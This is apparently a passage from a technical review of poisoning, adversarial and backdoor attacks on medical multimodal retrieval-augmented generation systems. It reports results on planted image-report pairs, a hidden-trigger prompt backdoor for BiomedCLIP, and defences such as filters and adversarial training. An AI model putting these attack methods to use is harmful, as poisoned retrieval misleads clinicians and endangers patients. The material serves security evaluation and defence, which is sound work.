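Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted 40 image-report pairs in each collection, less than 1% of the entries. They altered the images slightly so that many searches would find them, and used a language model to add plausible errors to the reports, such as a milder or more severe finding. The attacker did not know which images users would submit. The retrievers were three general encoders, CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP, which compared images with images.

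With CLIP on the IU-Xray chest X-rays, a planted report ranked first in 33% of searches and in the top five in 76%. If planted reports had been as likely to be retrieved as any others, at least one would have ranked in the top five in less than 5% of searches.

The attack had a smaller effect on answers, reducing performance by an average of 8.8% across all tasks. Yang and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, which doubles the apparent loss on yes/no questions. The table converts their yes/no results with SigLIP back to ordinary accuracy. The generator received one report per question.

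| Generator | IU-Xray, no retrieval | IU-Xray, clean collection | IU-Xray, planted reports | MIMIC-CXR, no retrieval | MIMIC-CXR, clean collection | MIMIC-CXR, planted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 98.0% | 94.5% | 62.0% | 65.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 80.7% | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 61.3% | 75.6% | 72.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% or less | 77.6% | 74.1% | 50% or less | 73.3% | 67.6% |
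| LLaVA-Med | 57.3% | 74.4% | 72.4% | 83.0% | 84.4% | 79.5% |

Planted reports lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 5.8 points. In nine of the ten comparisons, the system still did better with the tampered collection than without retrieval. The exception was LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR.

These averages understate the harm to individual patients because many searches did not return a planted report. When a planted report ranked first, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did no better than guessing on CRC100k, a set of tissue images in nine classes, although both had done well with a clean collection. The images for which this happened may have been harder than average, so the planted reports may explain only part of the drop.

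Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the retriever's output, but their attack still requires some way to query the retriever or a copy of the same encoder. Even in the version that does not use the retriever's internal weights, the attacker has to measure how changes to an image affect its embedding. A copy of the encoder is easy to obtain if the hospital uses a public model.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, tested much heavier tampering, using CLIP and OpenCLIP as retrievers. On IU-Xray, LLaVA-Med was 75.5% accurate without retrieval and 86.7% with a clean collection. Accuracy fell to 77.2% at a poisoning level of 15%, still better than without retrieval, and to 71.2% at 35%, which was worse. F1 rose from 58.0 to 79.0 with clean retrieval and fell to 51.4 at the highest poisoning level.

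None of the planted-report experiments used PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP or MONET. Biomedical encoders might be easier or harder to mislead, depending on how close together they place similar X-rays in their embedding space.

### Cleaning up altered images

Shang and colleagues tested four methods that process an image before it reaches the retriever. The table gives Medusa's success rate for pneumonia with each.

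| Defence | LLaVA-Med | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52% | 51% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 55% | 51% |
| Compression and rebuilding by a neural network | 57% | 44% |
| Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model | 43% | 39% |

The paper does not say which retriever or size of change these figures refer to, so the reduction is uncertain. The rates for all three attack methods are consistent with BiomedCLIP and a limit of eight brightness levels. In that setting, Medusa succeeded 66% of the time with LLaVA-Med and 57% with LLaVA. If the figures refer to that setting, the diffusion model prevented about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacker also did not try to get around the defences, and one who knew about them might succeed more often.

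Cleaning can also remove medical detail. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for BiomedCLIP in *BAPLe++*, using a different kind of attack. Their attacker shares a tampered prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the text encoder to a classification task. The model then works normally except on images with a hidden mark, which it assigns to a class the attacker chose. The attack works only if the hospital uses the attacker's prompt, so it would not affect a retriever that doesn't use such a prompt.

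On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, the hidden mark worked every time. Blurring the images only reduced its success rate to 91%. Moving pixels around reduced it to 57%, but also lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on unmarked images from 84% to 49%. Khan and colleagues' defence, which learns a new prompt from a small set of trusted images, reduced the success rate to 54% and kept that accuracy at 83%.

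Another approach is adversarial training, in which the encoder learns from attacked images. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) applies a version of this to a medical CLIP model. On ChestX-ray14, a public set of chest X-rays, AUROC was 0.730 on unaltered images and 0.571 under attack, not far above guessing. On CheXpert, the figures were 0.876 and 0.724. The method also left a large gap in retrieval with everyday photographs. With BLIP, a general image-text model, the score for finding the right text was 90.9% on unaltered images and 58.3% under attack.

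### Filtering planted reports

Yang and colleagues tested seven filters against planted reports, using CLIP on IU-Xray. The table gives the share of searches that returned at least one planted report.

| Filter | First result | First five results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 75.9% |
| Remove unusual groups of images | 30.9% | 72.9% |
| Remove unusual groups of texts | 33.3% | 75.9% |
| Remove pairs whose image and text do not match | 29.9% | 57.9% |
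| Remove texts with unlikely wording | 30.7% | 74.1% |
| Remove results unlike the other results | 29.6% | 74.1% |
| Remove results with very high similarity | 25.2% | 70.4% |
| Remove results with low similarity | 32.6% | 73.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective under all the filters. But checking whether the image and text match reduced its success by 18 points, almost a quarter, for the first five results. For a system that uses only one report, the best filter removed very similar results. A hospital would also need to know how many genuine reports each filter discards, especially because the best match for a patient may be very similar.

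A better encoder might improve the matching check, but BiomedCLIP may be a poor choice because it performs poorly on hospital reports. Ko and Park altered single findings and found that such small edits can cause errors even in encoders trained on reports.

People also struggled to find the planted texts. Yang and colleagues asked two medical PhD candidates to look for them among 200 texts. The candidates' average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 texts were planted and 0.09 when two were. They saw only the texts, so a radiologist who could compare each report with its X-ray might find more.

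A hospital could also control who adds reports. Zuo and colleagues recommend, but did not test, signed records of where each entry came from, a way to restore an earlier version of the collection, and expert review of doubtful additions. These controls would not protect against an altered patient image, because the image never has to enter the collection.
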